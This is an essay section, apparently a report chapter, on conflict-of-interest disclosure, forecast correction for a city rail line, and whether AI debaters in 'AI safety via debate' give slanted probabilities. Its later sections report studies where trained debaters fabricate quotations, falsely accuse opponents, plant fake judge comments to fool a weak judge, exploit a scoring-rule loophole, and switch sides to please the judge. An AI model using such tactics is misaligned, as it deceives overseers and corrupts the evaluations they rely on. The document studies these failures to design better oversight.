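The full results appear in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The experiment had 147 students, some of whom advised others on the value of jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate. Some advisers earned more when the listener's estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. The researchers told only some listeners about the incentive for high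 estimates.

| Average across the jars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion to the listener | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

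Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4 but hardly changed their private estimates, which earned them a bonus if accurate. The extra exaggeration was therefore mostly strategic misreporting, not self-persuasion. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Listeners who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but not far enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Cain describes another experiment that may explain why. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as what the population of the United States is, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and warning students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down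 made no significant difference.

A weakness of the coin experiment is that people tended to undervalue the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes brought listeners closer to the truth. Cain and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four local houses, which participants could judge better. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. A later repeat of this experiment also found that disclosure increased exaggeration, but found little effect on listeners' estimates, so the harm to listeners is less certain than the effect on advisers.

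Disclosure can work better when advisers are free to refuse a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers told a partner how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. The partner could see only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the right number. When every adviser earned more for a high estimate, disclosure again made the advice more biased. It was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 without it.

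In another experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to be paid for an accurate estimate or a high one, which created a conflict of interest. When advisers could keep their choice secret, 63 per cent chose the conflict, but only 33 per cent did when they had to disclose it. As a result, the average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it. Partners were right 14 per cent of the time without disclosure and 35 per cent with it. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, required disclosure reduced the share who accepted the conflict from 39 per cent to 16 per cent, and voluntary disclosure reduced it to 23 per cent.

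The city could use this finding when it hires consultants by announcing that it will publish their terms of payment. Some may then turn down a bonus that depends on the line going ahead. The contractor's own engineer doesn't have that choice, and disclosure might just encourage the engineer to exaggerate more.

The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on the adviser's profession. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, probably by reminding them to put clients first. Among people only playing the role of adviser, it tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Rail forecasters are professionals, which is encouraging, but they may see the contractor, not the city, as the client they should put first.

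Cain and Banker (2020) are more pessimistic about disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, they argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A council that reads about a forecaster's bonus will rarely know whether the forecast is a lie, a sincere mistake or correct.

Disclosure can also put social pressure on the listener. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports experiments in which disclosure reduced people's trust in the advice but could also make them worry that rejecting it would signal distrust. Council members who have to work with the contractor for years might have the same worry.

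### Correcting forecasts from past projects

The city can use the outside view to correct a forecast without guessing at the forecaster's motives. Suppose the contractor predicts 15,000 passengers a day, and the city counts ridership as high if it reaches 10,000, two-thirds of the forecast. If 5 of 20 comparable lines reached at least two-thirds of their forecasts, the city can start with a probability of 0.25 that ridership will be high.

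This correction requires enough comparable projects, and it assumes that the new forecaster is about as biased as the earlier ones.

The British government uses a similar method for public projects. Its main guide to appraising them is HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). In the *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias, the Treasury asks officials to adjust estimates of costs, benefits and duration using data from past or similar projects, and then to allow for what is unusual about the new one. It also provides standard percentages, called uplifts, for when better data is unavailable. The uplift ranges in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* draw on a 2002 review by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

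| Type of project | Increase in construction time | Increase in capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |

The ranges are wide enough that the choice of uplift can determine whether a project goes ahead. Suppose the rail line counts as standard civil engineering, and construction accounts for 100 of the costs in the city's calculation. A 3 per cent uplift reduces the payoff from 100 to 97 if ridership is high and from −50 to −53 if it is low. This raises the decision threshold from 0.33 to 0.35, so a forecast of 0.40 still favours building. With a 44 per cent uplift, the payoffs are 56 and −94 and the threshold is 0.63, so the same forecast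 counts against building. A contractor who can't influence the ridership forecast might argue for a low uplift instead.

These standard uplifts also cover only time and cost. To correct an inflated ridership forecast, the city would need records of past demand.

Some evidence suggests that adjusted cost estimates are reasonably accurate. On British rail projects, estimates that included uplifts and contingency allowances rose by only about 7 per cent on average as the projects advanced. But a blog post from the LSE argues that optimism bias persists in British government appraisals despite the uplifts, using the high-speed railway HS2 as its example. One troubled project can't show whether the uplifts help, because its appraisal might have been even more optimistic without them.

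A more serious objection is that promoters can anticipate a known uplift. A promoter who expects a project to cost 100 and knows the city will add 44 per cent can submit an estimate of 69, which the city will raise to about 100. If an honest promoter submits 100, the city will raise it to 144, and the promoter may lose the contract to a less honest rival. If every promoter submitted 69 for a project that cost 100, costs would exceed estimates by about 44 per cent, and the uplift would look right. Accurate adjusted estimates are therefore weak evidence that promoters have become more honest.

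Direct evidence that promoters do this is hard to find. The advisers in the coin experiment may have done something similar when they raised their suggestions after disclosure, but they were students guessing how a stranger would react. A real promoter who submits an absurdly low cost estimate risks losing credibility, and engineers can check many construction costs.

Ridership forecasts are harder to check and just as easy to inflate. If the contractor predicts 20,000 passengers instead of 15,000, the line needs only half the predicted number to reach 10,000. Perhaps 8 of the 20 past lines carried at least half of their predicted passengers. The city would then raise its corrected probability from 0.25 to 0.40 and build the line.

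The city can prevent this by leaving the contractor's forecast out of the calculation. It could look up lines that serve similar neighbourhoods at similar fares, and count how many carry at least 10,000 passengers a day. The contractor might still try to influence which lines count as similar, so neutral evaluators should choose the lines before anyone looks up their passenger numbers.

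## What the evidence predicts about AI debaters, and how the predictions have fared

Instead of hiring consultants, the city could have AI systems argue about the rail line. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of debate as a way to supervise AI systems that may know more than the people checking their work. The two debaters are equally capable, and the judge may be a person or a weaker AI system. Developers can use the verdicts as rewards in training, so that the systems learn to argue in ways that win. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win should learn to be honest.

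Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with a known answer, such as maths problems. In a policy debate, the judge decides what should be done, and facts come up only along the way. Suppose two AI debaters argue for and against a city building a transit line, and the judge asks each for the probability of high ridership. The judge then picks whichever debater made the better case about building, and nobody scores the two probabilities. An analyst who needed a ridership estimate might still take one from the transcript.

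### From winning to a slanted probability

The reason to distrust these probabilities can be set out in four premises.

1. The debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict.
2. The verdict depends partly on the probabilities the debaters state.
3. Each debater chooses which probability to state.
4. Training a debater to win, or telling it to win, changes the probability it states.

If all four premises are true, the debater arguing for the line will state a higher probability than its opponent, even when both have the same evidence. The first three establish only that a debater could gain by biasing its estimate. The fourth, that it does so, needs the most evidence.

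The city paid the contractor's forecaster for accuracy, so the forecaster stood to lose money by exaggerating. When the threshold was secret, it exaggerated by s/(2k), where k was the size of the accuracy payment. For a debater rewarded only for winning, k is zero. Its reward does not tie its report to its credence, so only the judge and the opponent can limit how far it exaggerates.

A simple invented model illustrates how well they might do that. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.30, and a debater shifts its number by x in its own side's favour. The shift raises its chance of winning by bx, because the number helps its case, and lowers it by cx², because the opponent can attack a number that the evidence doesn't support. The debater's chance of winning is highest when x is b/(2c). Attacks work better when the evidence is clear, so c is larger then. The table uses a b of 0.2.

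| Evidence about ridership | c | Supporter states | Opponent states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the evidence is clear, both debaters' estimates about ridership are below the threshold of 1/3, so neither supports building. When the evidence is ambiguous, the supporter's estimate is above the threshold. Both debaters exaggerate equally, so each wins half the time, but either would win slightly less often if it alone stopped exaggerating. The formula doesn't include the debater's own credence.

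### Whether a debater needs desires

Motivational bias, by definition, comes from how desirable something is to whoever is making the estimate. One could object that an AI system doesn't want anything, so evidence about hopeful shopkeepers and loyal football fans doesn't apply to it.

Being assigned a side to argue shifted people's factual beliefs more than wanting an outcome shifted their probability estimates. Some of the shift in beliefs may not come from desire, since people leaned towards their assigned side even when they believed the judge had already decided the case.

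An AI debater also has a side. Its probabilities could shift, whether or not it wants anything, if it reads the evidence with that side in mind or if training has made it more likely to produce winning arguments. "Motivational bias" might then be the wrong name, but the city's estimate would have the same problem.

This answers the objection but doesn't prove that the human results carry over to AI debaters. A person who spends 15 minutes preparing a case remembers some arguments better than others, and a language model may handle its material quite differently. The human experiments are a reason to expect a bias in AI debaters, but only experiments on AI systems can show its size.

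### Four predictions

The human evidence and the incentives suggest four things about AI debaters on opposite sides of a policy question:

- They will state different probabilities for the same facts, each favouring its own side.
- The gap will be larger where the evidence is ambiguous.
- Most of it will survive the exchange of arguments, as it did among human debaters.
- It will be largest when the probability is close to the decision threshold.

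The last prediction comes from the incentives and has the least support from human experiments. If the evidence supports a ridership probability of 0.02, no believable exaggeration will reach 1/3, so the supporter would do better to argue that a busy line is worth more than the city thinks. If the evidence supports 0.30, a small exaggeration could win the debate.

The fourth prediction can also help distinguish two explanations for slanted estimates. A debater that shades its estimates to win has no reason to do so when they can't affect the verdict. A debater whose reading of the evidence has shifted towards its side would give slanted estimates either way, as the human debaters did.

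The first prediction is easier to test with AI systems than with people. Rail engineers may have joined the industry because they already believed in trains, but two copies of the same model start out identical. If researchers give the copies opposite sides and the same evidence, a consistent difference in their estimates must come from what the researchers told them. A third copy with no side provides a baseline. If the estimates are 0.42 from the supporter, 0.24 from the opponent and 0.30 from the neutral copy, the supporter has shifted up by 0.12 and the opponent down by 0.06.

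Because a model's answers vary, researchers still have to repeat the test many times, and they also have to swap which copy speaks first. Two copies can also share a mistake. If the evidence supports 0.15, all three answers are too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) used a similar arrangement, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides to persuade a neutral copy. It studied how firmly the model holds its opinions, rather than what the debaters believe about the facts. Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would ask opposed AI debaters to estimate the probabilities of shared facts. The available experiments each cover part of the argument.

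### What moves the judge

The first premise is true by design when developers train debaters on verdicts. When they only tell an existing model to debate, the model earns no reward, and the argument depends on how it responds to an instruction to win.

The second premise is less certain, though AI judges can be swayed by what they read. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one-sided arguments steer models' answers to contested yes-or-no questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tried to bias judges of debates about who had committed a crime. Its AI judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate as an AI safety method.

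Other results suggest that judges often stick with what they already think. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral and opinion questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Although different pairs of models debated each question, the judge chose the same answer about 85 per cent of the time on average. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the judge's prior beliefs, but one answer may also have been easier to defend. According to its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate corrects human judges but not weaker AI ones.

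A judge probably has no firm opinion about ridership on one city's proposed railway, so the debaters' numbers may influence the judge more than they would on a familiar moral question. But the debaters may not know much more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weaker judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

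None of these experiments isolates the effect of a stated probability. Researchers could do so by changing "0.25" to "0.40" in one speech of a finished transcript and checking whether the verdict changes.

### What training to win does

The best evidence on the fourth premise comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both solver and critic in debates about difficult maths problems. The solver answered a problem, and the critic attacked the answer. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest, so with six votes for the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

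Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic either to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that an answer was right. By the end it rarely did, and it nitpicked in the same way under both sets of instructions because the reward for winning had overridden the instruction to be fair.

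This is a bad sign for the policy case. If a developer told an AI debater to argue hard but give honest probabilities, training on verdicts might gradually weaken the effect of that instruction, as it did with the critic's.

The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. In one set of experiments, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations from the solver's work, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the judge. A debater could also invent a ridership figure in this way.

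Yet training on verdicts also pushed the solver towards correct answers. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training to win soon led it to solve the problems properly despite the instruction, presumably because correct answers won more often. Honesty can be the easiest way to win where a judge can check the facts, even roughly. This fits the prediction that bias will be smaller where the evidence is clear.

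Although the critic nitpicked, it also helped the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver with no critic, it learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge itself. Sixty per cent of the way through training, it did this almost every time. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one, compared with 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. To get these results, they had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every debate.

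A debate can therefore help a judge reach a good verdict even if one debater's statements are slanted, just as a defence lawyer may help a jury without giving a balanced account of the evidence. But an analyst who takes a debater's probability from the transcript is relying on that debater, and the judge's accuracy doesn't make the estimate reliable.

The debaters in this experiment argued about maths problems, which have right answers, and they didn't state probabilities. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges will find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning on questions without a checkable answer, such as whether a city should build a railway.

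### Confidence in winning

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) did ask AI debaters for a probability, but it was the probability of winning the debate. The models' average confidence rose from 72.9 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by the end. When the researchers told models that their odds were even, confidence started at 50 per cent but still rose to 57 per cent.

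Only one side can win a debate, so average confidence across both sides should be 50 per cent. The models were overconfident, averaging 72.9 per cent. The rise to 83 per cent is especially hard to justify because by then each model had seen its opponent's arguments.

High confidence on both sides of a single debate is weaker evidence. Suppose half of all opening speeches are strong and half are weak. A strong speech always beats a weak one, and two equal speeches each win half the time. A debater that has seen only its own strong speech should put its chance of winning at

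0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.75.

If both speeches happen to be strong, both debaters will say 75 per cent, and neither is mistaken, because they have seen different speeches. Debaters with weak speeches should say 25 per cent, so the average over many debates should still be 50, and bias shows up as a departure from 50.

The human tournament debaters were also overconfident, but less than the models. Before the debate, the two sides' estimated probabilities of success added up to about 106 per cent, while the models' starting confidence implies a total of about 146 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the human debaters were asked about other debates on the same motion and were paid for accuracy.

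Confidence in winning also differs from belief about the facts. A debater could expect to win with a case it considers false if it thinks the judge is easy to persuade. Among the human debaters, the two biases did not generally go together. Prasad and Nguyen's results make it more plausible that AI debaters misjudge the strength of their own side, but the city can't use them to predict how far a ridership estimate would move.

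### Which side a model chooses

In some versions of debate, the debaters choose their own sides. If a model chose the side it believes, its choice would be evidence about the facts. Carro and colleagues tested whether models do this, using o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researchers asked each model 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, five times each and took its most common answer as its prior belief. They also reworded the questions to check whether the answers held, and dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent, leaving 145. They then described to each model a judge whose character conflicted with the model's belief, and asked which side it would like to argue. For example, one model had put duty above retribution, so the researchers described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

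The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when the researchers didn't describe the judge. The judge in the debates didn't play the character described, so the description alone was enough to change the models' choices.

In the city's case, an AI debater that learns the council wants the railway may volunteer to argue for it, so its choice of side may reflect the council's preference more than the railway's merits. The result also makes the threshold prediction more plausible, because a model that adapts its side to the judge might adapt its numbers too. However, Carro and colleagues studied values and opinions, not factual probabilities.

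Carro and colleagues also found that models won more often when arguing for what they believed, and take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. The result resembles the slight advantage that human debaters had when their assigned side matched their earlier beliefs. But the models may have won more often because they and the judge had similar opinions, so that a model arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's. Looking only at questions on which the judge disagreed with the debater would help separate these explanations.

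The quality of an argument was a poor guide to what the model believed. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the ones that contradicted the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. A council that took a well-supported speech as a sign of sincerity could be badly misled.

### Motives without a side

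Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether models respond to the cues that bias people. They repeated four studies of political opinion, which had originally involved 8,558 people, on ten mostly small models. In one of the original studies, telling participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation made them more likely to agree with their party about an energy law.

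Pate and colleagues compared the models' average answers under each condition with people's, using a measure that equals 1 when two sets of results are in the same order and is around 0 when they are unrelated. The highest score was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the study of the energy law, but the same model scored −0.26 in another study. They concluded that the models do not reproduce human motivated reasoning.

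This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a reminder about party loyalty should have little effect on a model with no party. The measure also shows only whether the models' opinions shifted as people's did, so it would not detect other kinds of shift. Many models refused to answer so often that the researchers had to exclude them from some comparisons, and they excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four.

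The models also had no side to argue. If assigned roles bias estimates more than wishes do, we would expect motivational cues to have weak effects, and the experiment can't rule out a large bias in debaters.

### Giving a model a role

Two later experiments used newer models and came closer to assigning them a side. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) told twelve models to act as various kinds of investor and assess 3,575 financial reports by American companies. One role was a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. Each model gave two scores from −1 (bad news for the company) to +1 (good news), one meant to be a neutral reading of the evidence and another that could reflect the investor's preferences.

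The supposedly neutral score shifted with the role, by an average of 0.20, or a tenth of the scale, for the four roles in the main analysis. Some of this shift could have occurred because models in different roles looked up different passages in the report. To test that, Asaad and colleagues gave every role the same passages, and 69 per cent of the shift remained. For the short seller, the median share remaining across models was 89 per cent. Most of the bias therefore came from how the models interpreted the passages.

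Asaad and colleagues then made the model a neutral analyst again and described the investor as its client. Instead of being a short seller, for instance, the model now served someone worried about losses. The effect on the neutral score fell by a median of 73 per cent compared with when the model played the investor, which fits the human evidence that being given a role matters a good deal.

The average of 0.20 overstates the effect of a typical role, because the researchers chose the four roles with the strongest effects. The average also varied widely between models, from 0.02 for one version of Google's Gemma 4 to 0.40 for a small Llama model. Larger models were not consistently less biased. The roles changed the scores, but the experiment can't establish which score was closest to the truth, because nobody knows the correct score for each report.

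In the second experiment, reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The instructions for some copies included a short paragraph expressing the view that it does, while the instructions for others expressed the opposite view. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each copy ran ten rounds of ten statistical analyses and then chose one of the 100 to report.

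The two groups tended to report opposite effects. The gap between them was 72 per cent of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had studied the same data. Miao and colleagues found similar divisions on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. GPT-5.4 produced similar gaps. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also reports that AI analysts given different personas reach different but defensible conclusions from identical data.

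The copies were reporting what the data showed, not what they believed overall, so strong prior beliefs don't excuse these results, though they can reasonably affect how someone interprets a new study. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with support for welfare, the two groups still reported opposite effects, though the gap was less than half as large.

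The two groups' results were almost the same in the first round of analyses, but grew further apart with each round as the copies decided what to try next. For example, two copies found nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. One took it as evidence of harm, while the other suspected that differences between countries had produced it and set out to control for them. Choosing which analysis to report widened the gap further.

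Either response would be reasonable from an honest analyst, which makes this kind of bias hard to catch. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the reports, and a majority of human reviewers with advanced statistical training agreed with it on 31 of 40 sampled reports. If the city let AI debaters do their own research on ridership, each could produce a competent analysis supporting its side. Each analysis in the experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a debater could run many before choosing one.

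These results support the first prediction and also suggest that the gap may grow as the debaters do more research. A debater may show little bias when it answers immediately but a lot after an afternoon of analyzing the data.

The copies in this experiment, however, were assigned beliefs and had no debate to win. A model told that immigration reduces support for welfare may treat that as information or as part of a character to play. A debater told to argue for a railway gets no information about how busy the trains will be. Assigning only a side could have a smaller effect, or a reward for winning could make the effect larger.

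### A changed belief or only a changed answer

None of these experiments can show whether a model's belief changes or only the probability it reports. With people, researchers can make answers private and pay for accuracy, then treat any remaining bias as probably sincere. But a €50 prize gives a language model no obvious incentive to be accurate, and the model may keep playing its role even when told that nobody else will see its answer.

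It is unclear what should count as a model's credence. Carro and colleagues used the answer a model gives consistently when it has no side, which they acknowledge is a fairly weak measure. Another approach is to look at what the model does. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured both stated beliefs and behaviour. Persuasion changed GPT-5's stated beliefs considerably, but these only partly matched its behaviour, so whether a researcher concludes that the model changed its mind could depend on the measure.

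The reasoning that models write before answering offers some clues about whether their bias is deliberate or sincere. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to get the problem wrong, which looks like deliberate misreporting. The copies that analysed the immigration data gave seemingly sincere reasons for interpreting the same result in opposite ways. But a model's written reasoning may also be part of the role, so it can't settle the question.

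The persuasion results also cast some doubt on the prediction that the gap will persist after the debaters exchange arguments. If a few relevant facts can change what a model says it believes, a good opponent might persuade an AI debater more readily than human debaters were persuaded. But Prasad and Nguyen's models became more confident as the debate went on, which suggests the opposite. Neither experiment tracked two opposed debaters' estimates of the same fact throughout a debate.

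The threshold prediction is also untested, but one experiment could test both. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same file on the rail line, assign them opposite sides, and ask each for the probability of high ridership before and after they debate. The ridership evidence would be the same in every debate, but a failed line would cost the city 50 in half of them, which puts the threshold at 1/3, and 100 in the other half, which puts it at 1/2. If the evidence supported a probability of about 0.30, a supporter that shaded its numbers to win would gain more from a small exaggeration in the first half, where it could push the estimate past the threshold. If the copies' estimates were equally far apart in both halves, the gap would more likely come from the role itself than from an attempt to win.

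## Getting usable credences from AI debaters

After an AI debate about its rail line, a city may still need a probability estimate for ridership. It can adapt the safeguards that analysts use with experts who have a stake in the decision. Some are easier to apply to AI debaters, because a developer sets the debater's rewards and can run the same model as often as necessary.

### Paying a debater for accuracy

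Suppose a developer adds an accuracy payment to the reward for winning. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and the debater also receives k times the quadratic score for its ridership probability. The supporter of the line has a credence of 0.25, and the judge backs whichever side the supporter's number favours. Reporting just over 1/3 then turns a certain defeat into a certain win, and costs the supporter an expected

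k(1/3 − 1/4)² = k/144.

To deter this lie, k must exceed 144 times the reward for winning, the same ratio as for the contractor's forecaster and the bonus.

A report of 0.25 scores 0.94 if ridership is low and 0.44 if it is high, a difference of 0.5. With k at 144, the ridership figure would therefore change the debater's reward by 72 times as much as the verdict would, which would make it hard to teach the model to argue.

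Most judges will consider more than one number, which makes the problem smaller. If the false report raises the chance of winning by only Δ, k has to exceed 144Δ.

| Rise in the chance of winning | Accuracy weight needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|
| From 0 to 100% | 144 |
| 10 percentage points | 14.4 |
| 2 percentage points | 2.9 |
| 1 percentage point | 1.4 |

A debater can still gain from smaller exaggerations. If its chance of winning rises steadily with its report, at a rate of s, it does best by exaggerating by s/(2k), like an expert who doesn't know the threshold. If raising the report by 10 points adds 2 points to the chance of winning, for example, s is 0.2. A weight k of 2.4 then makes reporting 1/3 no better than honesty, but the debater would still gain by reporting 0.29. With a weight of 10, its best report is 0.26. The developer could estimate s by editing the numbers in finished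 transcripts, as suggested earlier.

Boutilier mentions that the incentive can also be weakened by choosing between the options partly at random, with better options more likely. A city that did this would sometimes build a bad line. Nothing is built after a training debate, so the developer can randomise with little harm, although the model also learns less about which arguments work when the verdict is noisier.

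### What training with scoring rules has achieved

Researchers have trained models with scoring rules, but on ordinary questions rather than debates. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence.

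It might seem that the model could do well by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of zero. But if an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports p honestly, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This would not always be true with a logarithmic penalty, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the zero for an answer that is certainly wrong.

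Models do exploit this kind of loophole. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a smaller model trained on the squared penalty alone ended up giving answers that were almost never right, with confidence near zero. A debater allowed to choose which facts to forecast might likewise pick ones with obvious answers, so the analyst should set the questions.

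Damani and colleagues measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. A model with 80 per cent confidence that is right 60 per cent of the time has a gap of 0.20. They tested the model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs it needed. The average gap was 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers and 0.03 for the model trained with the scoring rule. On maths problems, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The scoring rule reduced accuracy on the paragraph questions only slightly, from 63.0 to 62.1 per cent. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

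The city may have to wait ten years to score a rail forecast, or may never be able to, so developers would have to train debaters on questions that are answered sooner and hope that the honesty carried over. Some evidence suggests it might. When Damani and colleagues tested the model on six other sets of questions, its average gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for right answers and 0.40 for the original model. This is a clear improvement, but 0.21 is still seven times the gap on the kind of question used in training. A forecast of ridership in ten years also differs from all these questions much more than they differ from each other.

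The model analyzed its own uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, which may have helped. This resembles asking litigants to list the weaknesses in their case. A developer could easily ask a debater to do the same before giving a number, but the model in the experiment had no side to defend.

The main reason for caution about these results is that the model had no side to defend. Its stated confidence did not affect whether its answer counted as right, whereas a debater's stated probability can affect whether it wins.

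### A report that the judge never sees

A developer could remove that effect by having the debater make its case and then report its probability privately, without the judge seeing it. The developer would reward the speeches based on the verdict and the private report based on a scoring rule. Since the report couldn't change the chance of winning, s would be zero, and an honest report would maximize expected reward for any positive k.

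Boutilier's compensation rule leads to the same design, and it is easier to apply here because the developer sets the debater's reward and so knows it exactly. But compensating the loser in full would leave neither debater with a reason to argue well. The developer only needs to cancel what a debater gains from the credence it reports, and can do that without compensation by hiding the credence from the judge.

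The debater's instructions would also have to change. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the instructions forbade debaters to concede and described winning as the primary objective. A model that followed them literally might think it was supposed to slant its probabilities. The request for a private report should state that the debate is over and that the report can't affect the result. This must be true, because the debaters would have a stake in their reports again if the developer later let the reports influence which debater won.

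Rewarding a debater separately for winning and for its private report may not keep the two behaviors separate, because both rewards train the same model. Training to win could change how the model evaluates evidence. Its private report would then be sincere but biased, as human debaters' answers seem to have been.

The developer also needs something to score the debater's private report against. If the outcome is years away, the developer could reward the debater for matching the estimate of a copy of the model that has no side to argue. This would discourage the debater from leaning towards its own side, but would also teach it to repeat the copy's mistakes. Damani and colleagues' results support using a scoring rule when the reported number affects nothing but the score. Nobody seems to have tested private reports from a model trained to win debates.

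### Leaving the probability to a model with no side

The nuclear regulators' separation of proponents from evaluators is easy to copy. Two debaters would argue about the evidence, and a model not assigned to either side would read the debate and state the probability.

There is a theoretical reason to limit the debaters to evidence. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study how to pick the winner when each debater cares only about winning. They assume that arguments are verifiable, so the facts limit what a debater can argue. Ticket records come close to meeting this assumption if the judge can check them, because a debater can't produce genuine records of passengers who never travelled. A bare figure of 0.40 doesn't meet it, because a debater can state that figure whatever the evidence shows.

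Probabilities stated in the speeches might still influence the neutral model. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to ignore persuasive language and consider only whether the original answer was correct. The city could tell its neutral model to ignore any probabilities in the speeches, but deleting them would be safer. In Cain's experiments, a suggested figure strongly influenced the people who saw it, even after a warning.

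The drawback is that the neutral model may have less information than the debaters. If each debater has spent an afternoon analysing ticket data, a model that reads only their speeches gets only the evidence the two sides chose to mention. The city could give the neutral model the same files and the same time to analyse them, at extra cost. If the neutral model is a copy of the debaters, it will also share any mistakes they learned in training. A model from another company would help only to the extent that its training differed.

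Alternatively, the city could ask a debater for its probability before telling it which side it will argue. Carro and colleagues recorded models' opinions this way, though not their probabilities. The debater should have time to study the evidence first, since an immediate answer would be neutral but poorly informed. In the motorcycle case, students who read the file before learning their side were less biased than those who read it afterwards.

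A probability recorded before the debate can't reflect anything that comes out during it. If the opponent reveals that a bus company plans a competing route, the earlier estimate is out of date, and both debating models have a side. The city could give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model that has no side and see how far its estimate differs from the earlier one.

### Making the probabilities the subject of the debate

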